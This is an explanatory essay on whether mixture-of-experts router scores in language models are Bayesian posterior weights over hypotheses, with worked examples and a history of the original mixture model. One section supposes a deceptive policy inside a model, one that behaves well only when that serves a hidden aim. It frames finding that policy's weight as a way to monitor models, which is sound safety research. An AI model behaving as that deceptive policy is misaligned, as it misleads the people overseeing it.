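# Whether mixture-of-experts router probabilities are posterior weights over hypotheses

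## What a router computes, and what it would mean to call its scores posterior weights

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. A small component, the router, gives every expert a score, and the scores determine which experts run and how much each contributes. In most designs the scores are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities. Some researchers have described them as Bayesian posterior probabilities, meaning degrees of belief in competing hypotheses given some evidence. This description is attractive for AI safety because some theories of how a model can behave well in one context and badly in another treat the model as a weighted mixture of policies, and router scores seem an obvious place to look for the weights.

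### Tokens, the residual stream and experts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a linear map turns each vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

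*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer moves information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

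A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with N parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*). Each of these layers has its own experts and router. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, has 32 such layers with eight experts each, and runs two experts per layer for each token. Its routers therefore compute 256 scores for every token. DeepSeekMoE has 27 such layers, each with 64 routed experts, of which six run for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token.

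Models are built this way to add parameters without a proportional increase in computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse version of the layer for this purpose and reached 137 billion parameters with it. Current models use sparsity for the same reason. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them on any one token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes sparsity much further, activating 16 of its 896 experts.

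### The arithmetic of routing

Let $x$ be the vector for one token as it reaches the layer. The router multiplies it by a matrix with one row $w_i$ per expert, and in some models adds a constant $b_i$. The result is one raw number per expert, a logit:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i .$$

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* describes this single linear map as the standard router in modern open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The softmax function then makes the logits positive and scales them to sum to one:

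$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Top-k routing keeps the set $S$ of the k experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. In the common form that Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, takes as the template, the surviving scores are rescaled to sum to one, and the layer adds the weighted outputs of the chosen experts to the token's vector:

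$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad (i \in S), \qquad y = x + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x) .$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, itself a vector. Shared experts, where a model has them, add their outputs to the sum.

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router gives a token logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718, 1.000 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. With top-2 routing, experts 3 and 4 don't run on this token. The remaining two scores add up to 0.881, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.731 and 0.269. The layer multiplies the output of expert 1 by 0.731 and the output of expert 2 by 0.269, then adds the sum of the two vectors to the residual stream.

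The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 11, 10 and 9 give the same scores as logits of −8, −9, −10 and −11. A score therefore measures an expert only relative to the others in its layer, and the softmax scores add up to one even for a token that suits none of them.

Published models vary this recipe, which can change the weights. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) follows the steps above, but with 16 experts instead of four. Shazeer and colleagues add random noise to the logits, select experts, and then apply the softmax. Apart from the noise, this gives the same weights. *EMO* (2026) does not rescale the softmax scores after selection, so the weights on the chosen experts add up to less than one. Kimi K3 uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its router maps 7,168 numbers to 896 logits and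 applies the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each logit separately, giving scores between zero and one. It then adds a correction to each score, selects the 16 experts with the highest corrected scores, and normalises their uncorrected scores. For the four-expert token, with two experts selected and the corrections set to zero, the recipes compare as follows.

| Recipe | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Sum |
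|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, all experts run | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 1.000 |
| Softmax, top-2, rescaled | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Softmax, top-2, not rescaled | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Sigmoid, top-2, rescaled | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The same logits can thus give expert 1 a weight anywhere from 0.546 to 0.731. Anyone who interprets a gate score as a degree of belief has to specify which of these weights they mean.

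Developers train the router's matrix together with the rest of the network to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting corrections reach the router through the chosen experts. This standard setup has no separate labels for which expert was the right one.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose Anna cooks dinner on 70% of evenings and Ben on the other 30%. Anna oversalts the soup 10% of the time, and Ben 50% of the time. Tonight the soup is too salty, and we want to know who cooked.

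The 0.7 and 0.3 are the prior probabilities, the weights on the two hypotheses before anyone tasted the soup. The likelihoods are the probabilities of a salty soup under each hypothesis, 0.1 for Anna and 0.5 for Ben. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.07 and 0.15, then divides each product by their sum, 0.22. The posterior probabilities are 0.318 for Anna and 0.682 for Ben, so one salty soup has more than doubled the weight on Ben.

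Posterior weights are useful for combining predictions. Suppose the same cook also made the main course and was as likely to oversalt it as the soup. The probability that the main course is too salty is 0.318 × 0.1 plus 0.682 × 0.5, or about 0.37. This is a linear mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to an outcome. If the main course is too salty, we update again with the posterior from the soup as the prior, and the weight on Ben rises to about 0.91.

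Bayes' rule connects to the router because it can be written as a softmax. If the logit for each hypothesis is its log prior plus its log likelihood, up to a constant that all the hypotheses share, the softmax outputs the posterior. For example, the logarithms of the products 0.07 and 0.15 are about −2.66 and −1.90, and their softmax is again 0.318 and 0.682. But a softmax turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, so a router's use of a softmax doesn't show that its logits have this form.

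Nguyen-Nhat, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures*, state the literal reading and give assumptions under which it holds. They suppose that each token belongs to one expert, and that the vectors of the tokens belonging to expert $j$ scatter around the router's own weight vector $w_j$ in a Gaussian cloud of unit variance. The likelihood of a token vector $x$ under expert $j$ is then proportional to

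$$e^{-\|x - w_j\|^2/2} = e^{\,w_j \cdot x \;-\; \|w_j\|^2/2 \;-\; \|x\|^2/2} .$$

The last term in the exponent is the same for every expert and cancels when the scores are normalised. If all experts have the same prior, the result is the softmax of $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ with $b_j = -\|w_j\|^2/2$, which is the standard router. A router with different values of $b_j$ still fits the scheme, because unequal priors can account for the difference. On this account, top-k routing is an approximation that keeps the most probable experts and discards the rest.

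The derivation is neat and fits the way people in the field already talk. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) calls the softmax output of an ordinary router a "probability distribution" and suggests that each weight vector can be interpreted as the centroid of an expert. But the Gaussian clouds are an assumption, and the algebra works for any linear router with a softmax, whatever its token vectors look like. The hypotheses are also modest, since they concern only which expert's cloud a token vector came from, and the evidence is the token vector itself. Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues use the idea to design a new router that takes account of which experts tend to run together. On a standard text benchmark, it lowers perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.55 to 34.29 in a model with 216 million parameters. This result suggests that the probabilistic picture is useful for designing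 routers, but it is weaker evidence about what the scores in an existing model mean.

### Why the router attracts this reading

The hypotheses that interest safety researchers are about behaviour. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model's distribution over text as a weighted sum of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, with weights that shift with the prompt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that further training then acts as evidence about which character the AI assistant is. For example, training on answers that contain insecure code raises the weight on a malicious or sarcastic assistant and lowers the weight on a competent and ethical one. The paper describes the result as a posterior distribution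 over personas, which the conversation conditions further.

Suppose one component of such a mixture is a deceptive policy, meaning one that behaves well only when doing so serves a hidden aim. Knowing its weight would be very useful, because a developer could monitor it during training or raise an alarm when a prompt increased it. Behaviour alone may reveal little about the weight, because the deceptive policy and an honest one would produce the same text much of the time. Developers would therefore want to find the weight inside the network.

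There is some reason to expect a network to carry such weights somewhere. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which the exact posterior is known, and they reproduced it to within a thousandth of a bit. Feed-forward networks of the same capacity, with no attention layers, had errors orders of magnitude larger. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that if the residual stream holds a sum of vectors, one for each possible task, and the coefficient on each vector is the posterior probability of that task, then two further transformer blocks are enough to approximate the correct Bayesian prediction. The theorem does not show that large language models use this arrangement. Neither result depends on experts or routers, but a router takes a linear reading of the residual stream,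 and such a reading could pick up coefficients stored in this way.

Routers are also easy to inspect, because they produce a short list of labelled numbers for every token, while most quantities inside a network take a good deal of work to interpret. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) gives this as a reason for studying Mixtral's routing, since a change in the type of prompt could change which experts run and how concentrated the scores are. A softmax over components called experts is the most literal candidate among the quantities that might represent a policy's weight.

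If expert 4 in the four-expert example were the deceptive policy, then on this reading its score of 0.032 would mean roughly that, given the text so far, the model assigns a probability of about 3% to the deceptive account of how it should behave. A prompt that raised the score to 0.3 would have made deception about ten times as probable. Top-2 routing would have kept the deceptive policy from contributing to the output for this token, but the router's scores would still include its 3%.

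### What would have to be true

That interpretation holds only if the router satisfies five conditions. A router could satisfy some of them and fail others.

1. The scores are probabilities of exclusive alternatives. Exactly one person cooked the soup, which is why the weights on Anna and Ben had to add up to one. The scores of a router add up to one because the softmax divides by the total. To be posterior weights they would also have to refer to alternatives of which exactly one is true, including in a layer that runs two or sixteen experts on the same token.

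2. The scores are conditioned on evidence as Bayes' rule requires. There has to be something that was observed, and a hypothesis has to gain weight in proportion to the probability it gave to that observation. Sensitivity to circumstances is not enough. A kitchen rota that puts Ben down for most Fridays gives weights that vary with the day, and it would give the same weights if nobody had tasted the soup.

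3. What the scores average are predictions. In the kitchen, 0.318 and 0.682 multiplied two probabilities of the same event, a salty main course. The gate scores would likewise have to multiply the probabilities that different hypotheses give to an outcome, such as the next token or the next action.

4. The experts stand for hypotheses about behaviour. Expert 4 would have to embody something like "act honestly while observed and otherwise pursue another goal", and go on embodying it from one token to the next. Since every layer has its own experts, there would also have to be some way of matching an expert in layer 3 with its counterpart in layer 20, or else a reason for singling out one layer.

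5. Training leaves the numbers meaning degrees of belief. A score of 0.032 would have to behave like a probability of 3%, so that among many tokens with that score the hypothesis was true about three times in a hundred. Next-token training would have to produce this property without being asked to, and the property would have to survive load balancing, the additional pressure that developers apply during training so that experts receive similar numbers of tokens.

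## Prior or posterior: the gate in the original probabilistic model

The mixture of experts began as a probability model, in which the gate score has an exact meaning. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a system of several small expert networks and one gating network, the predecessor of today's router. Each expert received the input and produced a complete prediction. The gating network received the same input and used a softmax to assign each expert a probability.

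### Drawing one expert for each input

Earlier systems of this kind blended the experts' answers in proportion to the gate scores and compared the blend with the correct answer. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this makes each expert cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes the task of all the rest. Hinton's lecture notes, *Mixtures of Experts*, show that training can then move an expert away from the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 8 and 14. The blend is 11, which is too high, so training lowers both outputs, including the 8 that was already too low.

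The remedy was to treat the gate scores as the probabilities of a random choice. Jacobs (2008), in *Mixtures-of-Experts*, a teaching note, sets out the resulting model in two steps. For an input $x$, the process draws one expert $i$ with probability $g_i(x)$. That expert then produces the output $y$ with probability $P_i(y)$, which also depends on $x$. Since nobody observes which expert was drawn, the probability of the output is a sum over all of them:

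$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, P_i(y) .$$

This is a linear mixture of the experts' predictions. In the 1991 paper, each $P_i$ was a Gaussian centred on the expert's output. For classification, $P_i$ can be a list of probabilities, one for each class.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the model on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, with two resonant frequencies as the input. The vowels formed two pairs, and the vowels within each pair were easy to confuse. Each expert could only separate classes with a straight line. In each run, training left two or three experts in use and gave the others scores of practically zero, and different experts handled different pairs. The mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the data to reach the target error, while ordinary networks needed 2,200 or more.

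### Gate scores and responsibilities

Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, attached the Bayesian vocabulary to this model. They call $g_i$ a prior probability, because the gating network computes it from the input alone, without the correct output. Once the output is known, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability that expert $i$ produced it:

$$h_i = \frac{g_i\, P_i(y)}{\sum_j g_j\, P_j(y)} .$$

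The usual name for $h_i$ today is the responsibility of expert $i$ for the data point. (The paper above is for a tree of gates and experts. The formula here is the version for a single gate.)

In the four-expert example, top-2 routing gave expert 1 a gate score of 0.731 and expert 2 a score of 0.269 for the token being routed. If the experts were complete predictors, as in the 1991 model, each would assign a probability to the next token. Suppose expert 1 gave the token that came next a probability of 0.05 and expert 2 gave it 0.60. Multiplying each probability by the expert's gate score gives 0.0366 and 0.1614, which sum to 0.198, the mixture's probability for that token. Dividing each product by this sum gives responsibilities of 0.185 for expert 1 and 0.815 for expert 2. Observing the next token therefore changes the odds from almost three to one for expert 1 to more than four to one for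 expert 2.

The gate score is the prior probability of choosing an expert, and the responsibility is the posterior probability that the expert produced the target, given the observed target. The literature has not always used the terms this way. In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues used "responsibility" for the share that the gate itself assigns. Recent work mostly uses the word for the posterior. For example, *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026) uses routing weights to choose an expert before the target is observed and responsibilities for the posterior afterwards.

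Jordan and Jacobs remark that "prior" and "posterior" have meaning in this context during training, when the correct outputs are available. The model treats data points as independent, so it draws a new expert for every input. The responsibilities for one token therefore affect the gate scores for the next only through parameter updates. In the kitchen example, by contrast, one cook made both courses, so the salty soup was evidence about the main course. A hypothesis weight over a whole text would likewise require a single draw for all of its tokens.

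In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) trained mixtures on ten vowels and in one version gave the gate the speaker's identity. The gate then sorted speakers roughly into men, women and children. It had no code for a new speaker, so the researchers tried the experts on three labelled vowels from that person, picked an expert, and used it for the speaker's other 17 recordings. The error rate on new speakers was 6.4%, compared with 15.1% for a mixture in which the gate and the experts received only the sound frequencies. Choosing an expert by its performance on earlier outputs and then keeping it is close to updating a hypothesis weight, but the researchers had to do this outside the gate.

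### The training signal for the gate

The responsibilities determine how training changes the gate. Let $L$ be the logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to the observed output. Training adjusts the parameters to increase it:

$$L = \log \sum_j g_j\, P_j(y) .$$

Raising the logit $z_i$ of one expert increases its own gate score and decreases the others. For a softmax, the rate of change of $g_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $g_i(1-g_i)$ when $j$ is the same expert as $i$, and $-g_i g_j$ otherwise. Putting these rates into the derivative of $L$ gives

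$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{g_i P_i(y) - g_i \sum_j g_j P_j(y)}{\sum_j g_j P_j(y)} = h_i - g_i .$$

The correction to each logit is therefore the posterior minus the prior. Each training example moves the gate's probabilities towards the posterior, which takes the target output into account. For a linear gate, the weight vector $w_i$ changes by $(h_i - g_i)\,x$ times the learning rate, so the correction also affects the scores of similar inputs.

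In the example, the signal is 0.185 − 0.731 = −0.546 for expert 1 and +0.546 for expert 2. Suppose the step changes each logit by half its signal. Expert 1's logit falls from 2 to 1.727 and expert 2's rises from 1 to 1.273, so their gate scores become 0.612 and 0.388. If the same vector came up again, expert 2 would start with a higher gate score than it did the first time.

The signal to the gate depends only on how the experts' predictions compare. If both experts had given the token a probability of 0.05, the responsibilities would have equalled the gate scores and the gate would not have changed, even though both predictions were poor. A high gate score in this model therefore indicates that an expert tends to predict better than the others on such inputs, but its predictions may still be poor.

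Responsibilities also control what the experts learn. Jacobs and colleagues compared weighting each expert's error by its gate score with weighting it by its responsibility. If two experts have equal gate scores and miss the target by 2 and 3, the gate-weighted rule gives corrections in the ratio 2 to 3, so the worse expert changes faster. With the Gaussian predictions of the 1991 paper, the responsibilities are 0.924 and 0.076, and the corrections are about 1.85 and 0.23. The better expert then learns about eight times as fast as the worse one, which is how experts come to specialise.

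Jordan and Jacobs also trained the model with expectation-maximisation, which makes the relation between prior and posterior especially clear. The algorithm first computes the responsibilities for all the data. It then trains the gate as a classifier, using the responsibilities in place of the missing labels for which expert produced each data point. They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with 16 experts at the ends of a tree of 15 gates. At the start, most of the posterior probabilities at each gate were near 0.5. During training, they moved towards zero or one for most of the examples, a sign that the gates were dividing the inputs increasingly sharply.

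There is a precise sense, then, in which a prior of this kind is informed by evidence. Averaging the responsibility of expert $i$ over all the outputs that the mixture considers possible, each weighted by its probability, gives back the gate score:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\, h_i(x, y) = \sum_y g_i\, P_i(y) = g_i .$$

The gate score is a forecast of the responsibility. If the mixture describes the data correctly, then among many inputs for which expert 2 has a score of 0.269, its responsibilities will average 0.269. The scores would then be calibrated, as degrees of belief should be, at least for the hypothesis "expert 2 produced this output". Training alone does not guarantee this. When it has converged on a gate with a bias term, each expert's gate scores and responsibilities have the same average over the whole training set, but they can still differ systematically on groups of inputs that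 a linear gate cannot separate.

All of this depends on experts that assign probabilities to the output. A transformer's experts instead produce vectors that later layers transform, so the router receives a different training signal.

### A gate that really is a posterior

"Prior" and "posterior" are relative terms. The weight on Ben after the soup was a posterior with respect to the soup and a prior with respect to the main course. A gate score is a prior with respect to the output, but it might still be a posterior with respect to the input. That possibility is the best argument for the Bayesian reading of routers.

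In 1994, Xu, Jordan and Hinton, in *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*, built a gate for which it is literally true. They added a step to the story of how the data arise. The process draws expert $j$ with a fixed probability $\alpha_j$, then draws the input $x$ from a density $P(x \mid j)$ that belongs to that expert, and only then produces the output. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each expert once the input is known:

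$$g_j(x) = P(j \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_j\, P(x \mid j)}{\sum_i \alpha_i\, P(x \mid i)} .$$

One of their simulations illustrates how the weights change through both stages. A quarter of the data had inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.5 and outputs near the line $y = 0.8x + 0.4$. The other three quarters had inputs spread evenly between 1 and 4 and outputs near the parallel line $y = 0.8x + 2.4$. Before anything is known about a data point, the weights on the two lines are 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose its input is 1.25, where the two ranges overlap. The input densities there are 0.4 and 0.333, so Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.286 and 0.714, which are what a perfect gate would output. Now suppose the output is 1.5. The first line passes through 1.4 at that input and the second through 3.4, so the weight on the first line rises above 0.99. The gate score of 0.286 is therefore a posterior given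 the input, and it serves as the prior when the output is observed.

Xu and colleagues made the change because expectation-maximisation has no closed-form update for a softmax gate, so each round needs an inner loop of approximations. Using Gaussian densities for the inputs gives a closed-form update. On the simulation above, the new method needed about 1.35 million arithmetic operations and the old one 5.31 million, with almost the same fit.

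The price is a different training objective. The new method maximises the joint probability of inputs and outputs, and its logarithm is the sum of two terms:

$$\log P(y, x) = \log P(y \mid x) + \log P(x) .$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts the outputs, and the second measures how well it describes the distribution of the inputs. Xu and colleagues point out that the solution therefore differs from that of the original model, which fits only the relation between input and output. Their gate is properly called a posterior because training fits the densities that Bayes' rule uses.

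Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues base their account of sparse transformers on this model, in which token vectors form a Gaussian cloud around each router vector. They also derive other routers from it, including one that compares vectors only by direction. On their account, top-k routing truncates the posterior, so the rescaled scores of 0.731 and 0.269 are the probabilities of experts 1 and 2 given that the token belongs to one of the two.

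Truncating a posterior does little harm when all the evidence has been observed and the discarded probabilities are small. But the router truncates its scores before the output is observed. Suppose that in the complete-predictor version of the example, expert 3, with its score of 0.087, would have given the next token a probability of 0.90, and expert 4 would have given it 0.01. If all four experts ran, the responsibility of expert 3 would be about 0.31. Top-2 routing sets expert 3's prior to zero, so its posterior is also zero whatever the evidence. The truncated scores are therefore a poor prior for inferring which expert was right, although they summarize reasonably well where the token vector lies.

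### The prior that the scores leave open

The Gaussian derivation can be turned round to ask what prior probabilities an existing router implies. If expert $j$ has prior $\pi_j$ and a cloud of unit variance around $w_j$, its logit is $\log \pi_j + w_j \cdot x - \|w_j\|^2/2$, apart from terms that all the experts share. Matching this with the router's own logit, $w_j \cdot x + b_j$, gives

$$\pi_j \propto e^{\,b_j + \|w_j\|^2/2} .$$

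Many routers have no bias that could absorb the squared length. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* and *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) both define the standard router without one. Without a bias, the implied prior is proportional to $e^{\|w_j\|^2/2}$, so an expert with a longer router vector is more probable before the token arrives.

The router does not determine these priors. Adding the same vector $c$ to every $w_j$ adds the same number, $c \cdot x$, to every logit, which the softmax cancels, so no gate score changes for any token. But the squared lengths of the $w_j$ change by different amounts for different experts, and the implied priors change with them.

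This is easy to check when each token vector is a single number. Suppose the router has weights 2 and 1 for its two experts and no bias. For the token $x = 1$, the logits are 2 and 1, and the scores are 0.731 and 0.269. The table shows the effect of adding the same number to both weights.

| Added to both weights | Cluster centres | Implied priors | Scores at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.818 and 0.182 | 0.731 and 0.269 |
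| −1 | 1 and 0 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.731 and 0.269 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.731 and 0.269 |
| −3 | −1 and −2 | 0.182 and 0.818 | 0.731 and 0.269 |

The four routers give identical scores for every token, not just for $x = 1$. Yet on the Gaussian reading, the router in the top row has a prior that strongly favours expert 1, and the router in the bottom row has a prior that favours expert 2 equally strongly. The assumption of equal priors is neither right nor wrong here, since a suitable shift makes it true.

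Large models allow just as much freedom. A shift by $c$ changes the log ratio of the priors of experts $i$ and $j$ by $(w_i - w_j) \cdot c$. Eight experts have only seven independent ratios, while $c$ has several thousand components. Unless the router vectors lie in a special arrangement, any set of priors can be produced by some choice of $c$.

*On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, two models with Gaussian experts that make the same predictions everywhere must have the same experts, and that their gates can differ only by a shift of this kind and a constant added to all the biases. Even unlimited data on inputs and outputs would therefore not determine the shift. *Fast Model Selection and Stable Optimization for Softmax-Gated Multinomial-Logistic Mixture of Experts* (2026) notes the same ambiguity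 for experts that predict categories, as a language model predicts tokens. A common remedy, used in *An Introduction to the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling* (Nguyen and Chamroukhi, 2017), is to fix the gate parameters of the last expert at zero (the second row of the table). This convention makes the parameters unique, but choosing a different expert as the reference would give different priors.

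A trained router does contain one particular set of weight vectors, but which set it contains has little to do with beliefs about experts. The corrections $h_i - g_i$ sum to zero across the experts, because the $h_i$ and the $g_i$ each sum to one. Plain gradient descent on the original model therefore never moves the average weight vector from its random starting point. The same holds for any training objective that depends on the logits only through a softmax. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step, pulls the average towards zero. The implied priors thus partly reflect the random initialisation and the optimiser's settings.

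The router of Shihab and colleagues is a recent example of how easily a gate can be called a posterior. It represents each expert by a subspace, a flat region through the origin of the vector space, and scores a token by how much of its vector lies in that region, multiplied by a concentration $\kappa_e$. They interpret the exponential of this score as a likelihood, but a proper likelihood must be divided by a normalising constant $Z(\kappa_e)$, which is hard to compute and differs between experts. They therefore choose a prior proportional to $Z(\kappa_e)$, so that the constants cancel and the gate is what they call an exact posterior.

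The algebra is correct, but the prior was chosen to produce the result. The stated justification is that the prior favours experts with lower concentration, but $Z(\kappa_e)$ grows with $\kappa_e$, so it favours higher concentration. For an ordinary router without a bias, the factor $e^{\|w_j\|^2/2}$ similarly cancels the normalisation of the Gaussian.

### Clusters of inputs and good predictions

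The shift would matter less if training fitted the Gaussian clouds to the token vectors. The centres would then describe the data, and one could estimate the priors from the number of tokens in each cloud. Xu and colleagues did this, but ordinary training does not. Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi (2024) show why in *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM*. In their statement of the classical model, the log probability of the data splits into a term for the inputs and a term for the outputs given the inputs. Only the second term contains the parameters of the gate and the experts, so the term for the inputs has no effect on training them.

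A softmax gate also doesn't need clustered inputs to work. Fruytier and colleagues draw all their inputs from one Gaussian centred on zero, and Bariletto and colleagues spread theirs evenly over a cube. In both cases the true gate is a softmax with different weight vectors for different experts. Someone who applied the Gaussian reading to these gates would wrongly infer several clusters of inputs, when the first case has only one and the second has none.

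The Gaussian reading also requires the clouds to have the same shape. Nguyen and Chamroukhi note that softmax gates and Gaussian gates are equivalent only under some restrictions. If one expert's cloud is wider than another's, the term in $\|x\|^2$ no longer cancels, and the true posterior contains squares of the token's components, which a linear router cannot compute. If the Gaussian reading is right, the average token vector in expert $i$'s cloud should differ from the average in expert $j$'s by exactly $w_i - w_j$, which researchers could check in a real model. Next-token training contains no term that would produce this difference.

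There is a weaker version of the claim that no data could refute. Let $\bar g_j$ be the average score of expert $j$ over all tokens, and define the cluster of expert $j$ as the distribution of tokens weighted by that score. Then

$$g_j(x) = \frac{\bar g_j \; p(x \mid j)}{p(x)}$$

holds for every gate and every distribution of tokens, with $\bar g_j$ as the prior. Bayes' rule is satisfied because the definition of the clusters makes it so. The kitchen rota has the same property. If it puts Ben down for 80% of Fridays, that number is the posterior probability of Ben given that today is Friday, and we can derive it from how often Ben cooks and how many of his evenings are Fridays. The calculation is sound, and nobody has tasted the soup.

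Whether this matters depends on what the posterior is used for. Hinton's lecture notes state that the aim of a mixture of experts is to group cases in which a single simple model captures the relation between input and output, not to find clusters of similar inputs. The groups can therefore separate very similar inputs and combine very different ones.

The two aims can conflict. If the experts in the earlier example gave the next token probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60 at every token in that neighbourhood, the original training rule would raise expert 2's gate score from 0.269 towards one, because its responsibility would exceed its score each time. A gate fitted only to the positions of the token vectors would stay at 0.731 and 0.269, because those positions would not have changed. The joint training of Xu and colleagues would have to compromise between the two aims.

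"Posterior" can therefore accurately describe a gate score when it refers to clusters of inputs, provided that something fixes the clusters. But the probability that a token vector came from an expert's usual region is not a degree of belief that the expert predicts well. In the original model, the responsibility measures that belief once the target is known, and the gate learns to predict the responsibility. If expert 4's score of 0.032 is a cluster posterior, it means the token's vector looks unlike those expert 4 usually receives. The score would be the same whether expert 4 then gave the next token a probability of 0.01 or 0.99.

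## What the score multiplies: vectors inside a layer, not predictions

In the original mixture of experts, the gate scores were probabilities of exclusive events, and each score multiplied the probability that an expert gave to the output. An expert layer in a language model instead multiplies vectors from several experts by their scores and adds the results, and the rest of the network then turns the sum into a prediction. This puts two of the five conditions in doubt: that the scores refer to exclusive alternatives, and that they average predictions.

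### Alternatives that run together

Qwen3-30B runs eight of its 128 experts on every token and combines their outputs. "Expert 12 handled this token" and "expert 40 handled this token" can both be true, so the experts' scores are not probabilities of mutually exclusive events, unlike those in the 1991 model. The hypotheses become exclusive if each is changed to the form "expert 12 is the best single expert for this token", with the other seven experts treated as a hedge. The layer's arithmetic is compatible with this reading but doesn't require it, because the layer never has to select a single expert.

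A softmax gate can still give nearly all the weight to one expert. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) shows that this depends on the gap between the two highest logits. With $K$ experts and a gap of $\Delta$, the experts below the top one together receive at most $(K-1)\,e^{-\Delta}$ of the weight. With 128 experts, a gap of 9.5 keeps their total under 1%. In the four-expert example, the gap is only 1, and the other three experts together receive 36% of the weight.

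Shared experts fit the exclusive reading even less well, because they have no score. Li's general formula adds their outputs outside the weighted sum. Kimi K2 adds one shared expert to the eight it selects from 384. If experts were rival hypotheses, a shared expert would always count in full, even though the others' weights already add up to one. It makes more sense as computation that every token needs.

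### What the applied weights add up to

Open models differ in whether they rescale the scores of the selected experts. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the rule for several of them. The table adds Kimi K3, whose recipe appeared earlier.

| Model | Experts run per token | Score function | Rescaled after selection | Sum of applied weights |
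|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | softmax | no | below one |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | softmax | no | below one |
| Granite 3.1 3B | 8 of 40 | softmax | yes | one |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 of 128 | softmax | yes | one |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | sigmoid | yes | one |

The difference matters because posterior probabilities can always be rescaled. Suppose three cooks have posterior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third turns out to have been abroad. Bayes' rule removes the third and divides the other two weights by 0.8, giving 0.625 and 0.375. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar rescaling in routers. They switched off the half of the experts with the lowest activation in every layer, then compared keeping the remaining weights as they were with rescaling them to add up to one.

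In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity rose from 9.00 to 17.21 when the weights were left unchanged and to 258,621.64 when they were rescaled. In OLMoE, it rose from 10.89 to 798.58 without rescaling and to 16,072.70 with it. Qwen3-30B normally rescales its weights, and the two treatments gave almost the same perplexity, 11.23 and 11.54. In the 3B Granite model, rescaling gave the better result. Rescaling, which Bayes' rule requires, therefore does little harm in models trained with it but greatly raises perplexity in models trained without it. This is probably because later layers adapt to expert outputs of a certain size relative to the residual stream, and rescaling makes those outputs too large.

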